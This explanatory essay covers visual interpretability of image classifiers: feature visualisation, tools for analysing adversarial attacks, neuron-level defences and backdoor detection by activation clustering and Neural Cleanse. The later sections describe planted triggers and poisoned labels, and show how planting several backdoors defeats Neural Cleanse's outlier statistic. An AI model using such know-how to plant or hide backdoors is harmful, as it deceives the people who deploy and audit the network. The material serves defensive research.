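The researchers themselves documented this reason well, but it favours readable inputs in general, not just images. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) call images the most natural symbols for what an image network has learned, and say that audio clips would probably be the natural symbols for audio.

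Researchers may have favoured images because people read them fastest, which is a plausible inference. A researcher skimming 500 neurons, with nine examples for each, might spend five seconds per neuron if the examples are thumbnails shown side by side, or about 42 minutes in total. If the examples are ten-second sound clips played one after another, each neuron takes a minute and a half, and the total rises to twelve and a half hours.

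Words are quick to read too, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that they lose detail. GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) has several neurons that detect floppy ears, and they seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them. The label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. A network may also detect things that people have no word for. This is a good argument against short labels, but a longer description could mention the droopiness, and a picture doesn't show which of its details the neuron responds to.

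### Convolutional layers keep the layout of the photograph

A convolutional layer keeps the layout of the input photograph, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats its activations as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for the neuron. A slice at one position shows everything the layer detected there, and a slice at one neuron shows where that neuron was active. Either slice can be laid over the photograph, so researchers don't have to invent a way to arrange the numbers.

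The layout of the input helps in the same way. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made heatmaps by calculating how fast the score for a class changes when each pixel changes slightly. The calculation produces a long list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. For each pixel, they ignored the signs, kept the largest number and put it back where the pixel had been:

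M(i,j) = max over c of |∂S/∂I(i,j,c)|

Here S is the score for the class, and I(i,j,c) is the brightness of colour c at row i and column j. The four-pixel classifier has only one colour. If S is its score for "vertical" minus its score for "horizontal", the map for the example picture has 0 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. The larger values are at the top right and bottom left pixels, the same two that reversed the classifier's answer in the earlier example.

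The last step produces a picture only because each pixel has a position in the image. If a bank's network took a customer's age, income and number of late payments as inputs, the same derivatives would be just as easy to calculate, but they would make a list or a bar chart, with no shape for anyone to recognise.

These heatmaps contained information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, although their network had learned only from class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%. The winner, whose training also used marked object positions, had an error rate of 29.9%, but when Simonyan and colleagues had used such training the year before, their error rate was 50.0%.

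Zeiler and Fergus used the layout for a more direct test. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's predicted label at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the label changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face but not the ball. They also used the square to check their reconstructions, and found that a neuron's activation dropped sharply when the square covered the part of the photograph shown in that neuron's reconstruction.

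The layout clearly made such pictures easy to produce. It is less certain whether the layout drew researchers to image networks in the first place, since they describe it as a useful feature of those networks rather than as their reason for choosing them.

### From handwritten digits to Distill

A better documented reason is that deep learning had its most striking early success with images. When Erhan and colleagues tried activation maximisation in 2009, they used handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12 pixels. They started the search for each neuron from nine random images and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. The pattern was worth displaying because it seemed to characterise the neuron rather than the starting point.

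With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, activation maximisation gave different results from different starting points. Erhan and colleagues thought it might be unrealistic to expect simple pictures of neurons from larger images, although they hoped that convolutional networks would help. They had no objective way to compare activation maximisation with the two other techniques they tried, so they compared the pictures by eye and preferred activation maximisation because its results looked more interesting.

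In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a convolutional network in the annual competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus open their paper with this result and complain that nobody knew why such networks worked so well, so people could only improve them by trial and error. Simonyan and colleagues say that understanding these networks had become "particularly relevant" because they were now the standard choice for recognising images. Simonyan's group applied activation maximisation to a network trained on ImageNet, apparently for the first time, and produced recognisable images for whole classes.

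Zeiler and Fergus then used pictures to improve a network. In the first layer of Krizhevsky's design, they saw neurons for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between. The second layer showed artefacts because the first layer sampled patches four pixels apart and missed some detail. They halved this spacing and shrank the patches from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The share of photographs whose correct label was not among the network's five highest-ranked labels fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

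Some of this gain may have come from the network's extra connections in some later layers rather than from looking at pictures. But a lower error rate on the benchmark that everyone was watching was good publicity for visualisation. Hohman and colleagues say that people often credit this paper with popularising visualisation in machine learning, although researchers had been visualising neural networks long before it.

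Pictures of networks then reached a much wider public. In June 2015, the Google blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described a program that repeatedly altered ordinary photographs to strengthen whatever a chosen layer responded to. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each round made it look more like one, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Google released the code as DeepDream. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a post that shares its title with the *Building Blocks* article, recall that DeepDream "grew into a small art movement".

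They also say they continued the research behind it. Much of that work appeared in Distill, an online journal whose articles included interactive diagrams. *Feature Visualization* came out there in 2017, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018 and the activation atlases in 2019. According to *Feature Visualization*, most of the notable earlier papers on the technique had presented a new way to keep noise out of the images as one of their main points, so for several years much of the progress consisted of better pictures.

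All three Distill articles studied InceptionV1. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says it chose this network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) adds that researchers had mostly tuned activation maximisation for InceptionV1, which made the method awkward to apply to other networks.

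Each study of an image network also gave later researchers results to check their own against. Dey and colleagues had no numerical measure of whether their results for InceptionV1 were right, so they compared them with a catalogue of its neurons that Olah and others had published. A researcher who switched to an audio network would have had no such catalogue. Many researchers probably stayed with images for this kind of practical reason, without deciding that images mattered more.

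### What came from the neuroscience of vision

Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have recorded single cells in the visual cortex of animals while showing the animals different patterns. They wanted to find each cell's preferred stimulus, the pattern that makes it respond most. The best known of these researchers are David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who studied cats. One theory held that some cells stand for particular objects or people, such as one's own grandmother. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) say that this research inspired early work on explaining image networks, which also described one neuron at a time by what activates it.

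Research on network internals borrowed vocabulary from neuroscience. Zeiler and Fergus describe activation maximisation as a search for a unit's "optimal stimulus". A Stanford web page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, uses the same term and cites work on receptive fields, the patterns or regions to which a cell responds. Erhan and colleagues compare their approach to the study of individual neurons in the brain and report units that resemble the "complex cells" of the visual cortex. They took their photograph patches from a study of how "simple cells", another type in the same area, might acquire their properties.

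But shared words don't prove where the idea came from. Looking for whatever makes a component respond is an obvious approach, and computer scientists could have thought of it without the experiments on cats. Zimmermann and colleagues say only that work on single units was "possibly inspired" by neuroscience, and the evidence from the early years doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

Dey and colleagues later explicitly borrowed neuroscientists' idea of a tuning dimension, a property of the stimulus that accounts for much of the variation in how a group of cells responds. For cells that detect edges, one such property is the angle of the edge. To find these properties automatically, the researchers recorded activation vectors from a million photographs and looked for the main directions in which the vectors varied. They then generated a series of images along each direction and looked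 at what changed from one image to the next.

They first tried this on 28 artificial stripe detectors that differed in the width, angle and phase of the stripes. PCA recovered width and phase but missed angle, perhaps because its directions must be at right angles to one another. Independent component analysis, which has no such requirement, recovered all three. It also found all seven properties that Dey and colleagues expected in the first two layers of InceptionV1, including contrasts between pairs of colours. But they warn that judging what changes across a series of images is subjective and that people tend to notice the change they expect, which weakens the evidence from InceptionV1.

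According to Colin and colleagues, neuroscience has been moving from single cells to populations, and research on artificial networks has similarly been moving from single neurons to combinations of them. Researchers have kept using pictures through this change. To compare single neurons with combinations, Colin and colleagues illustrated both with sets of nine photographs. The neuroscience of vision therefore probably explains the focus on single neurons better than it explains the use of pictures.

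### What visualisation researchers brought

Visualisation was an established field with its own journals and conferences before its researchers took up deep learning. Hohman and colleagues surveyed research combining the two in 2018 and found it in those venues, at the main machine learning conferences and at a growing number of workshops, including one on visualisation for deep learning at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They also included Distill and company research blogs, which they considered highly influential.

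Visualisation researchers, who were newcomers to the field, expected a tool to be both useful and usable. Many of them interviewed AI experts about their needs before building anything, and some also tested the finished tool with users. Hohman and colleagues found that most work by AI researchers included no user studies.

Visualization researchers also brought interactive software. Some systems draw charts that update while a network is training, so an engineer can stop a failing run early. Others, such as LSTMVis and RNNVis, examine networks that process text. Neither kind depends on photographs, so the arrival of these researchers helps explain why so many results are visual, but not why so many of the networks take images as input.

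*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction had worked too separately. Machine learning researchers had developed powerful methods but displayed the results in basic ways, while human-computer interaction researchers had built rich interfaces without engaging deeply with those methods. The article combines powerful methods with a rich interface. For example, a user can point at a neuron's picture to see where in the photograph the neuron was active and which classes it supports.

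Its release also made such pictures easy to produce. Olah and Satyanarayan announced Lucid, a free software library for visualising networks, together with notebooks that reproduced the article's images in a web browser with one click. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, had already released two free tools for examining trained convolutional networks.

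These venues and tools probably strengthened the habit of relying on pictures. A conference on visualisation attracts papers that contain visualisations, and a free library for images makes images the easiest thing to study next. But the venues and tools could equally be signs of a demand that already existed, and the history doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The case for looking

The people who made these pictures saw them as more than a convenience or a habit. They mainly argue that a test measures only what it was designed to measure, while someone looking at a picture may notice a problem nobody had thought to test for.

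The best-known example comes from Mordvintsev and colleagues, who generated images for the class "dumbbell". Every dumbbell in the images had a muscular arm attached. The researchers guessed that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Testing the network on photographs like those it was trained on would not have revealed the problem, because nearly all of them would have included arms too. Photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor would have been a good test, but only someone who already suspected the problem would have thought to collect them.

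The arms are also better evidence than they would be in a set of photographs. *Feature Visualization* points out that optimisation can separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely appears alongside it in photographs. Mordvintsev and colleagues constrained their images to have some general statistics of natural photographs, such as similar neighbouring pixels. This constraint doesn't favour arms, so the arms very probably came from the network.

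Zeiler and Fergus had a similar experience with a neuron in a late layer. The nine photograph patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background, not the objects in front. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that adding a picture of a baseball to an image can change InceptionV1's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Hardly anyone would have thought to try this without the atlas, which shows what the network associates with sharks.

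A weaker version of the argument is that looking at pictures gives researchers a general feel for how a network behaves. One of the tools from Yosinski and colleagues displays activations live as a user moves in front of a webcam, and they found that this "helps build valuable intuitions". That may well be true, but intuitions are hard to check, and false ones can feel just as valuable.

These examples make a convincing case for using pictures to come up with hypotheses. They are much weaker evidence of how often looking at pictures leads to a discovery, because people publish their striking finds and not the times they found nothing or followed a false lead. The activation atlas article says that some of its comparisons were "cherry-picked". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its own interfaces speculative and asks whether neurons keep the same meaning across images, and whether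 the available methods for tracing an answer to its causes can be trusted.

The argument also depends on what the viewer can recognise. People know that an arm is not part of a dumbbell, but most would not notice an equally irrelevant pattern in a pump's vibration recording.

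## What do visual tools show about adversarial attacks?

An adversarial example looks almost the same as the photograph it was made from, and the two images produce almost the same activations in the network's first layer. By the last layer, the activations differ enough to produce different labels. An analyst wants to know at which layer the activations diverge and which neurons account for the difference, because that might show where to strengthen the network.

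Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called AEVis to study how adversarial examples mislead a network. They worked with two experts from the team that had won both adversarial attack contests at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. One expert wanted to know whether the network's processing of adversarial and normal examples split at critical "diverging points" or grew apart gradually, layer by layer.

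### Following a panda through AEVis

AEVis starts by picking out the neurons that matter for a prediction. Choosing the most active ones can mislead. In a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, the most active neuron responded to a ball, which has little to do with the label. AEVis instead looks for a small set S of neurons that would give nearly the same prediction without the rest, by minimising

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|²

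Here p(x) is the network's prediction for image x, p(x; S) is the prediction when only the neurons in S contribute, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and λ controls the penalty for large sets.

Trying every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so the program works on one layer at a time and gives each neuron a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. It estimates the effect of removing a neuron by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the prediction changes with that activation. Suppose the ball neuron has an activation of 9, and each unit adds 0.001 to the probability of "sheepdog". An ear neuron has an activation of 4, but each unit adds 0.05. Removing the ball neuron would lower the probability by about 0.009 and removing the ear neuron would lower it by about 0.2, so the ear neuron is the one to keep.

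Liu and colleagues call the selected neurons and their connections a datapath. For each layer, AEVis plots how similar the activations of the normal and attacked images are along their datapaths. The analyst opens a layer where the similarity drops, sees which neurons the datapaths share, and clicks on a neuron to see what it responds to and where in the image it is active.

The main case study used ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, and 1,000 photographs from the contest. The winning team's attack reduced the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.9%. One expert picked an attacked panda that the network labelled as a guenon monkey, then added ten more pandas and their attacked versions so that the result would not depend on one picture. The similarity stayed close to 1 in the early layers, dropped sharply at one layer and later fell to 0. At the layer with the sharp drop, the neuron that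 had lost the most activation responded to black patches like a panda's ear. In the next layer, a neuron for panda faces had also lost much of its activation.

To find out why the network labelled the attacked panda picture a monkey, the expert compared it with pictures of real monkeys. A neuron for monkey faces was active in the top right corner of the panda picture, where a dark strip lies between two bright ones, as on a guenon's face. In another case, the network labelled a cannon as a racket. It no longer detected the cannon's wheel but did detect the head and throat of a racket.

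The other expert gave the attacked panda image to VGG-16, an older network that the attack had not been designed for. The network classified the image as a beagle, apparently because a neuron that detects dogs' black noses responded to the panda's black ear. This time the plots showed no obvious point where the panda's datapath joined the beagles', so the expert had to choose a layer from experience.

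These explanations are plausible, but they depend on how two experts, who had also helped set the tool's requirements, interpreted a handful of images. A direct test would have been to restore the ear neuron's normal activation in the attacked image and see whether the answer went back to "panda", but Liu and colleagues do not report trying this.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in an extended version of *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found that comparing datapaths could show a divergence that isn't real. Several neurons often detect nearly the same thing, so the program may choose different neurons for two images that the network processes in the same way. In a small network they trained, two equally good datapaths for one photograph of a deer contained different neurons for the deer's head. Their new version of the program adds a penalty for differences between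 datapaths, so it favours shared neurons when others would work equally well.

One of the experts returned to the same panda and cannon. With the new version, the expert traced the panda error to an earlier layer, where a neuron for black and white edges had failed to detect the outline of the ear. The monkey's face now seemed to originate from an eye-like shape that the attack had created in the top right corner. Both papers say they found the root cause, but the second only traced the error further back.

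Cao and colleagues also ran the only large test of AEVis, checking how often the attacked image's datapath moves away from the original class and towards the wrong one at every step through the last eight layers. Across 100 classes, their method's average scores imply that it found this pattern in only about 4% of comparisons, against 1% to 2.5% for an earlier method called DGR. The criterion is strict, since a single layer that goes the other way rules a comparison out. Even so, the neat diagram of paths that part and merge seems far from typical. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, there is also no correct datapath to compare with, so a method scores well by finding the pattern they expected.

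*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such subsets of a network. It describes a way to find subsets that provably meet a robustness criterion when the input changes within set limits. For one picture of a bird, the subset with the guarantee included an early neuron that a sampling-based method had left out. A map of the neuron's activations showed that it was the only one in its layer to respond strongly to the noisy part of the picture. The paper says only that this suggests a connection with robustness. This is a reasonable use of a picture because the guarantee does not depend on it.

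### Comparing hundreds of attacks with Bluff

AEVis compares a few images at a time. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) is designed to summarise what an attack does to a whole class, which can mean more than 900 attacked images. Das and colleagues studied InceptionV1 with photographs from ImageNet and an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the pixels in many small steps, each raising the score of a wrong class chosen by the attacker. It keeps the total change below a limit, which Das and colleagues called the attack's strength and varied from 0 to 0.5.

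For each image, Bluff records a neuron's highest activation at any position. The median of these values over a set of images is the neuron's importance for that set. Bluff calculates it separately for normal images of the original class, normal images of the target class, and successfully attacked images at each strength. Subtracting a neuron's importance for normal images from its importance for attacked ones shows how much the attack excites it. A negative result means the attack inhibits the neuron.

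In each layer, Bluff keeps the ten most important neurons for each of the two classes and the five most important for each attack strength. It draws them as a graph, with lines for the strongest signals between neurons. Colour and position show whether a neuron is important only for the original class, only for the target class, for both, or only for attacked images.

In one example, the attack made InceptionV1 label diamondback snakes as vine snakes. The neurons that were important only for attacked images included several for blue things, such as blue birds, which was surprising because vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues suggest that the attack uses the blue neurons to indirectly reach later neurons for green leaves and green bumps, which support "vine snake". In another example, the attack made the model label pandas as armadillos through a neuron for small brown birds, which share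 an armadillo's round shape and colour.

They also compared a weak attack with a strong one by counting the neurons that were important only for attacked images:

| Original class and target class | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

Many of the neurons in the snake example responded to unrelated things, such as spider legs and car bonnets. Das and colleagues conclude that weak attacks work by "death by a thousand cuts", combining many features that have little to do with either class. They may be right, but Bluff counts only successful attacks. Weak attacks probably succeed on fewer photographs, so the two columns may differ in which photographs they cover as well as in attack strength. The counts also depend on how many neurons Bluff keeps in each layer.

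The only evidence for Bluff's usefulness is these usage scenarios, which its creators worked through themselves. They mention positive informal feedback and plan to run user studies. They also plan to let users delete neurons and see how the prediction changes, which would show whether the attack on the snakes needs the blue neurons.

### Ranking neurons by vulnerability

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, examine only the last convolutional layer instead of tracing datapaths. Neurons in this layer tend to respond to recognisable things and directly affect the class scores. This choice simplifies the analysis, but the analysis cannot show at which layer the network's responses to two images diverge. Their system ranks the layer's 512 neurons by two measures, one based on changing the image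 and the other on the neurons' contributions to the class scores.

For the image-based measure, the program replaces a small square of the normal photograph with the same square from the attacked version. It records how much the probability of the correct class falls or that of the wrong class rises. Repeating this across the photograph produces a vulnerability map. The program then measures how much the most sensitive pixels, by default the top 20%, overlap with the region where a neuron is active, using the same score as Network Dissection. Neurons with higher scores rank as more vulnerable.

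The other measure uses a neuron's contribution to a class, which is its average activation across the image multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class score. For each class, the program calculates a confidence interval for this contribution over many images. The neuron's score is the gap between the intervals for the original class and the wrong class, or zero if they overlap. If a neuron contributes between 2.0 and 2.4 to "plane" in images of planes, and between −0.3 and 0.1 to "car" in images of cars, the gap is 1.9.

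Li and colleagues tested the system on ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The network classified 8,200 of 10,000 test images correctly, and the PGD attack made it misclassify all of these. For planes that the network now labelled as cars, the contribution-based measure highlighted neurons 476 and 214. Neuron 476 responded to wheels in normal pictures of planes but stopped responding after the attack. Neuron 214, which normally responded to the wheels of cars, now responded to the wheels of planes. The network seemed to have detected the planes' wheels but treated them as car wheels.

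The image-based measure picked out a different kind of neuron. In an image of a cat that the network labelled as a dog after the attack, neuron 403 contributed about as much as before, so the other measure would have missed it. But the region where the neuron was active had moved from the cat's face to its feet. The same shift appeared in other attacked images of cats.

Another test used Places365, a larger collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. When the attack turned a boxing ring into a martial arts gym, a neuron for the ropes lost its activation and a neuron for people became more active. When it turned a cockpit into an aeroplane cabin, one neuron's active region moved from the instrument panel to the window.

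The vulnerability map is good evidence about regions of the image, because the program computes each value by changing some pixels and measuring the effect. It can still miss squares that matter only in combination. The link to particular neurons is weaker, since a neuron can be active in a sensitive region without causing the error. The contribution-based measure compares whole classes, so it may mostly find neurons that distinguish planes from cars, regardless of how the attack affects them. When Li and colleagues looked at cars that the network labelled as planes, the order of the neurons was reversed, as one would expect if that were true.

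Two outside specialists in adversarial attacks evaluated the system in sessions of about 90 minutes. Both were positive, but Li and colleagues guided them through cases the team had already worked out. Their approval suggests that the explanations made sense to them, but not that they would have found those explanations on their own. One specialist proposed pasting a car's wheels onto a plane to see how the network would respond. This would have been a good test of the explanation about wheels, but Li and colleagues do not report trying it.

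### The baseball and the shark

"Activation Atlas" compared the parts of its atlas of InceptionV1 that supported "grey whale" with those that supported "great white shark". One image on the shark side looked partly like a baseball, and the activations behind it also supported "baseball". The paper suggests that the network may have used the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

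Because of that suspicion, they added a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the answer to "great white shark", as mentioned earlier, and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

They then tested ten patches for each of several pairs of classes on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two photographs out of five, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that it was not just covering the original object, such as the whale. Adding noodles to a frying pan was less effective at getting it classified as a wok. The researchers say a weaker effect made sense because the noodles were closer to the middle of their comparison, but they offer this explanation only after reporting the result.

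The case shows that an atlas can lead to a specific, testable prediction that turns out to be correct, which is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of an attack that has already happened. It is unclear how often this works. The researchers say that some images in the atlas suggest patches with little or no effect, that they tested only one network, and that a more systematic search would probably find patches more effectively. The baseball next to the whale is also easy to see, so the case offers little evidence about the nearly invisible changes that AEVis and Bluff examine.

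### Have these tools led to better defences?

AEVis, Bluff and the system of Li and colleagues did not produce a tested defence. Liu and colleagues hoped experts would use the vulnerable neurons to design one, and Das and colleagues said designing one was their next step. One specialist who tried Li and colleagues' system suggested hiding the wheels in training images so that the network would have to learn other features of cars.

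More recent work has used similar comparisons to build defences. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, compared 500 pairs of normal and attacked images in a 12-layer transformer. The pairs stayed similar in the first three layers, grew less similar over the next six and diverged sharply in the last three. The difference built up more gradually than in the panda case, although the network and the attack were also different.

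The NeuroShield-ViT defence ranks neurons by activation times gradient, much as AEVis does. It finds neurons that rank highly for attacked images but not for normal ones, and multiplies their activations by a small number such as 0.1. On 100 ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack from 11.7% to 71.3%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. Applying the defence to the first layer alone gave high accuracy, even though attacked and normal images still looked very similar at that layer.

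These are large gains, but Islam and colleagues do not report the most important test, an attack designed to get around the defence. Their results for another network also call for caution, because its defended accuracy was 52.3% against 100 steps of PGD and only 44.2% against 20, although more steps should make the attack stronger. This could happen if the longer attack was more closely tuned to the undefended network.

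*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the choice of neurons to software. For each input, it records a graph of the active neurons and their connections. A second network learns to tell the graphs of normal inputs from those of attacked ones, and an explanation method finds the neurons that this second network relies on. DeepProv then switches off neurons that are active only under attack and moves the activations of others closer to their normal values. It tests each change and keeps those that improve accuracy on attacked inputs more than they reduce it on normal ones.

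Changing a single layer improved accuracy on attacked inputs by about 55% on average, and in some cases switching off one neuron improved it by 20%. The tests covered two image datasets and two malware datasets, so the method does not require inputs that a person can look at. It is closely related to what Das and colleagues had planned for Bluff, but nobody has to study the graph to choose a neuron.

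Changing activations can also harm performance on normal inputs. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes this problem in language models, where strengthening features linked to refusal makes the models harder to misuse but can make them worse at ordinary tasks. Using a classifier to decide when to intervene reduces the damage. *Detect and Suppress* applies the same idea to models that control robots, suppressing internal features to counter adversarial patches in the camera's view. It also cites a defence for CLIP, an image and text model that can mislabel an object when misleading words are written on it. The defence, Dyslexify, switches off the attention components that pass on information about writing, without retraining the model.

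## Can visual inspection of activations find a backdoor?

An analyst studying an adversarial example can compare the altered image with the original. An analyst looking for a backdoor usually has no such pair, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The analyst may have the network itself and sometimes its training data.

The network on the office door described earlier has learned to identify anyone in green-striped glasses as the manager. It gives the same label to a photograph of the manager and one of a stranger in the glasses, but it responds to the manager's face in the first and to the stranger's face and the glasses in the second. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference should be evident in the activations. If they are right, an analyst could find the planted photographs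 without knowing what the trigger looks like.

### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering is for people who have the training data but don't trust it. The method trains a network on all of it and records each input's activation vector in the last hidden layer. It then takes one class at a time, reduces each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, and splits the vectors into two groups with k-means. K-means places two centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

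Chen and colleagues also used PCA to plot activations in three dimensions. In the classes they had poisoned, the planted and legitimate inputs formed two distinct clouds, a split that did not appear in a clean class. The plots are good evidence for the premise, but the detector doesn't use them.

K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the program must distinguish a planted group from a natural one. The simplest rule is to compare the groups' sizes. If 1,000 photographs are labelled "manager" and 150 of them show strangers in the glasses, perfect separation would give groups of 850 and 150, whereas clean classes tend to split more evenly.

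Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. A point's score is its average distance to the other group minus its average distance to its own group, divided by the larger distance. A point at an average distance of 5 from the other group and 2 from its own scores (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. A high average score over all points suggests that the data form two groups.

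The slowest rule, exclusionary reclassification, involves training a new network without the 150 suspicious photographs and then using it to classify them. The glasses don't appear in the new network's training data, so it doesn't learn to connect them with the manager. If it labels 140 of the photographs "stranger" and 2 "manager", the score is 2/140, or about 0.01. By default, photographs with a score below 1 count as poisoned. If they had really shown the manager, the new network would still have labelled most of them "manager".

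Chen and colleagues tried all three rules on ten classes of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, each with and without poison:

| Measure | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs in the smaller group | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Exclusionary reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |

Only exclusionary reclassification clearly separates the two columns. The silhouette scores overlap, and the warning-sign class scored 0.09 with or without poison. It makes sense that exclusionary reclassification is the most reliable rule, because it is an experiment on the network, like pasting the cows onto grass, and doesn't depend on the shape of the groups.

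With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the program correctly sorted at least 99.8% of the inputs into poisoned and clean groups for every digit. Clustering the raw pixels the same way was right only 58.6% of the time, so the network's processing accounts for most of the separation.

K-means might instead split a varied class along some harmless line. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and planted altered 4s, 5s and 6s in it. The program still sorted 99.9% of the inputs correctly. A plot showed a likely reason. The planted digits lay close to ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another, because the network had been trained to separate 7s and 8s from 4s but not from each other.

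### What a person sees in a suspicious group

Chen and colleagues suggest showing the user a mosaic of thumbnails of a suspicious group's images, because the score that flags the group doesn't show what is wrong with it. In one test, a group labelled "speed limit" turned out to consist of stop signs, each with something like a Post-it note near the bottom. A user can see from this mosaic that the labels are wrong and that the note is probably the trigger. If the mosaic had instead shown speed limit signs photographed at dusk, the user would have known that the alarm was false.

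The mosaic is a picture of inputs, and the activations only determine which ones appear in it. The analyst doesn't have to interpret any neuron, which is probably why this step works so well.

It also works without images. Chen and colleagues had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The program split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews and listed the main topic words of each. The larger group's list included "bad" and "dull". The smaller group's list included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews. One review in this group began "Best indie of the year". A reader could spot the problem at least as quickly as in the mosaic, although this would be much harder with inputs people can't read, such as network traffic.

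Once someone has confirmed the poison, repairing the network can be quick. Chen and colleagues gave the planted digits their correct labels and continued training for 14 passes through those digits, whereas training a new network took 80 passes through the full data. In a network trained on data that was one-third poison, the combined error rate on clean digits and digits with the trigger fell from more than 30% to less than 2% for every class.

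### Searching for the smallest trigger

Activation clustering requires the training data, so it can't help someone who has downloaded only the finished network. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presents a test that searches for the trigger using only the network and some correctly labelled inputs. They considered looking for anomalies in the hidden layers but decided against it, because interpreting activations was still an open problem and a rule that worked for one network might not work for another.

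A backdoor is a kind of shortcut. In the office door network, a pair of glasses is enough to turn any face into "manager", but turning any face into "accountant" should take a much larger change. For each label, the program looks for the smallest pattern that produces that label when added to ordinary photographs. It adds a pattern by changing each pixel x to

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where Δ is the pattern's colour at that pixel and m is a number from 0 (leave the pixel alone) to 1 (replace it completely). The search minimises

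error(x′) + λ · Σm

The error is high when the network gives the altered photographs some other label. Σm, the sum of m over all the pixels, measures the pattern's size in pixels. The program adjusts λ, the penalty on size, so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the photographs. The search resembles activation maximisation, except that it penalises large patterns rather than unnatural ones.

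Every label has some pattern that produces it, even in a clean network, so the program has to decide whether any pattern is suspiciously small. Suppose that the search gives these (invented) sizes for a network that reads handwritten digits:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size in pixels | 62 | 71 | 58 | 12 | 66 | 75 | 90 | 69 | 64 | 55 |

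The two middle values are 64 and 66, so the median is 65. The distances from the median, in the order of the table, are 3, 6, 7, 53, 1, 10, 25, 4, 1 and 10. Their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.5. The program multiplies this by 1.4826 to get 9.64. This scaling makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 9.64.

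The index is 53/9.64, or 5.5, for digit 3 and 2.6 for digit 6. No other digit exceeds 1.1. The program flags any label with an index above 2 if its trigger is smaller than the median. It therefore reports digit 3 as the target of a backdoor. It ignores digit 6 because that label's trigger is larger than the median, which means the label is unusually hard to reach.

The program produces this result without human inspection. But suppose the attacker has also planted backdoors for digits 0, 2 and 9, with triggers of 10, 14 and 16 pixels respectively. The median is still 65, but the adjusted deviation rises to 25.9. Digits 0 and 3 now score 2.1 and 2.0, just above the threshold of 2, while digits 2 and 9 score just below it, so the program misses two of the four backdoors. If digit 8 also has a backdoor, with a trigger of 18 pixels, the median falls to 42 and the program flags nothing. Someone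 looking at a bar chart of the ten sizes would immediately see five short bars and five long ones.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their test could detect at most three infected labels out of ten for handwritten digits, and had trouble with more than eight out of 43 for traffic signs. But the search still found the correct trigger for every infected label. They suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers by eye. This seems sensible, because the statistic assumes that most labels are clean and the defender doesn't know whether they are.

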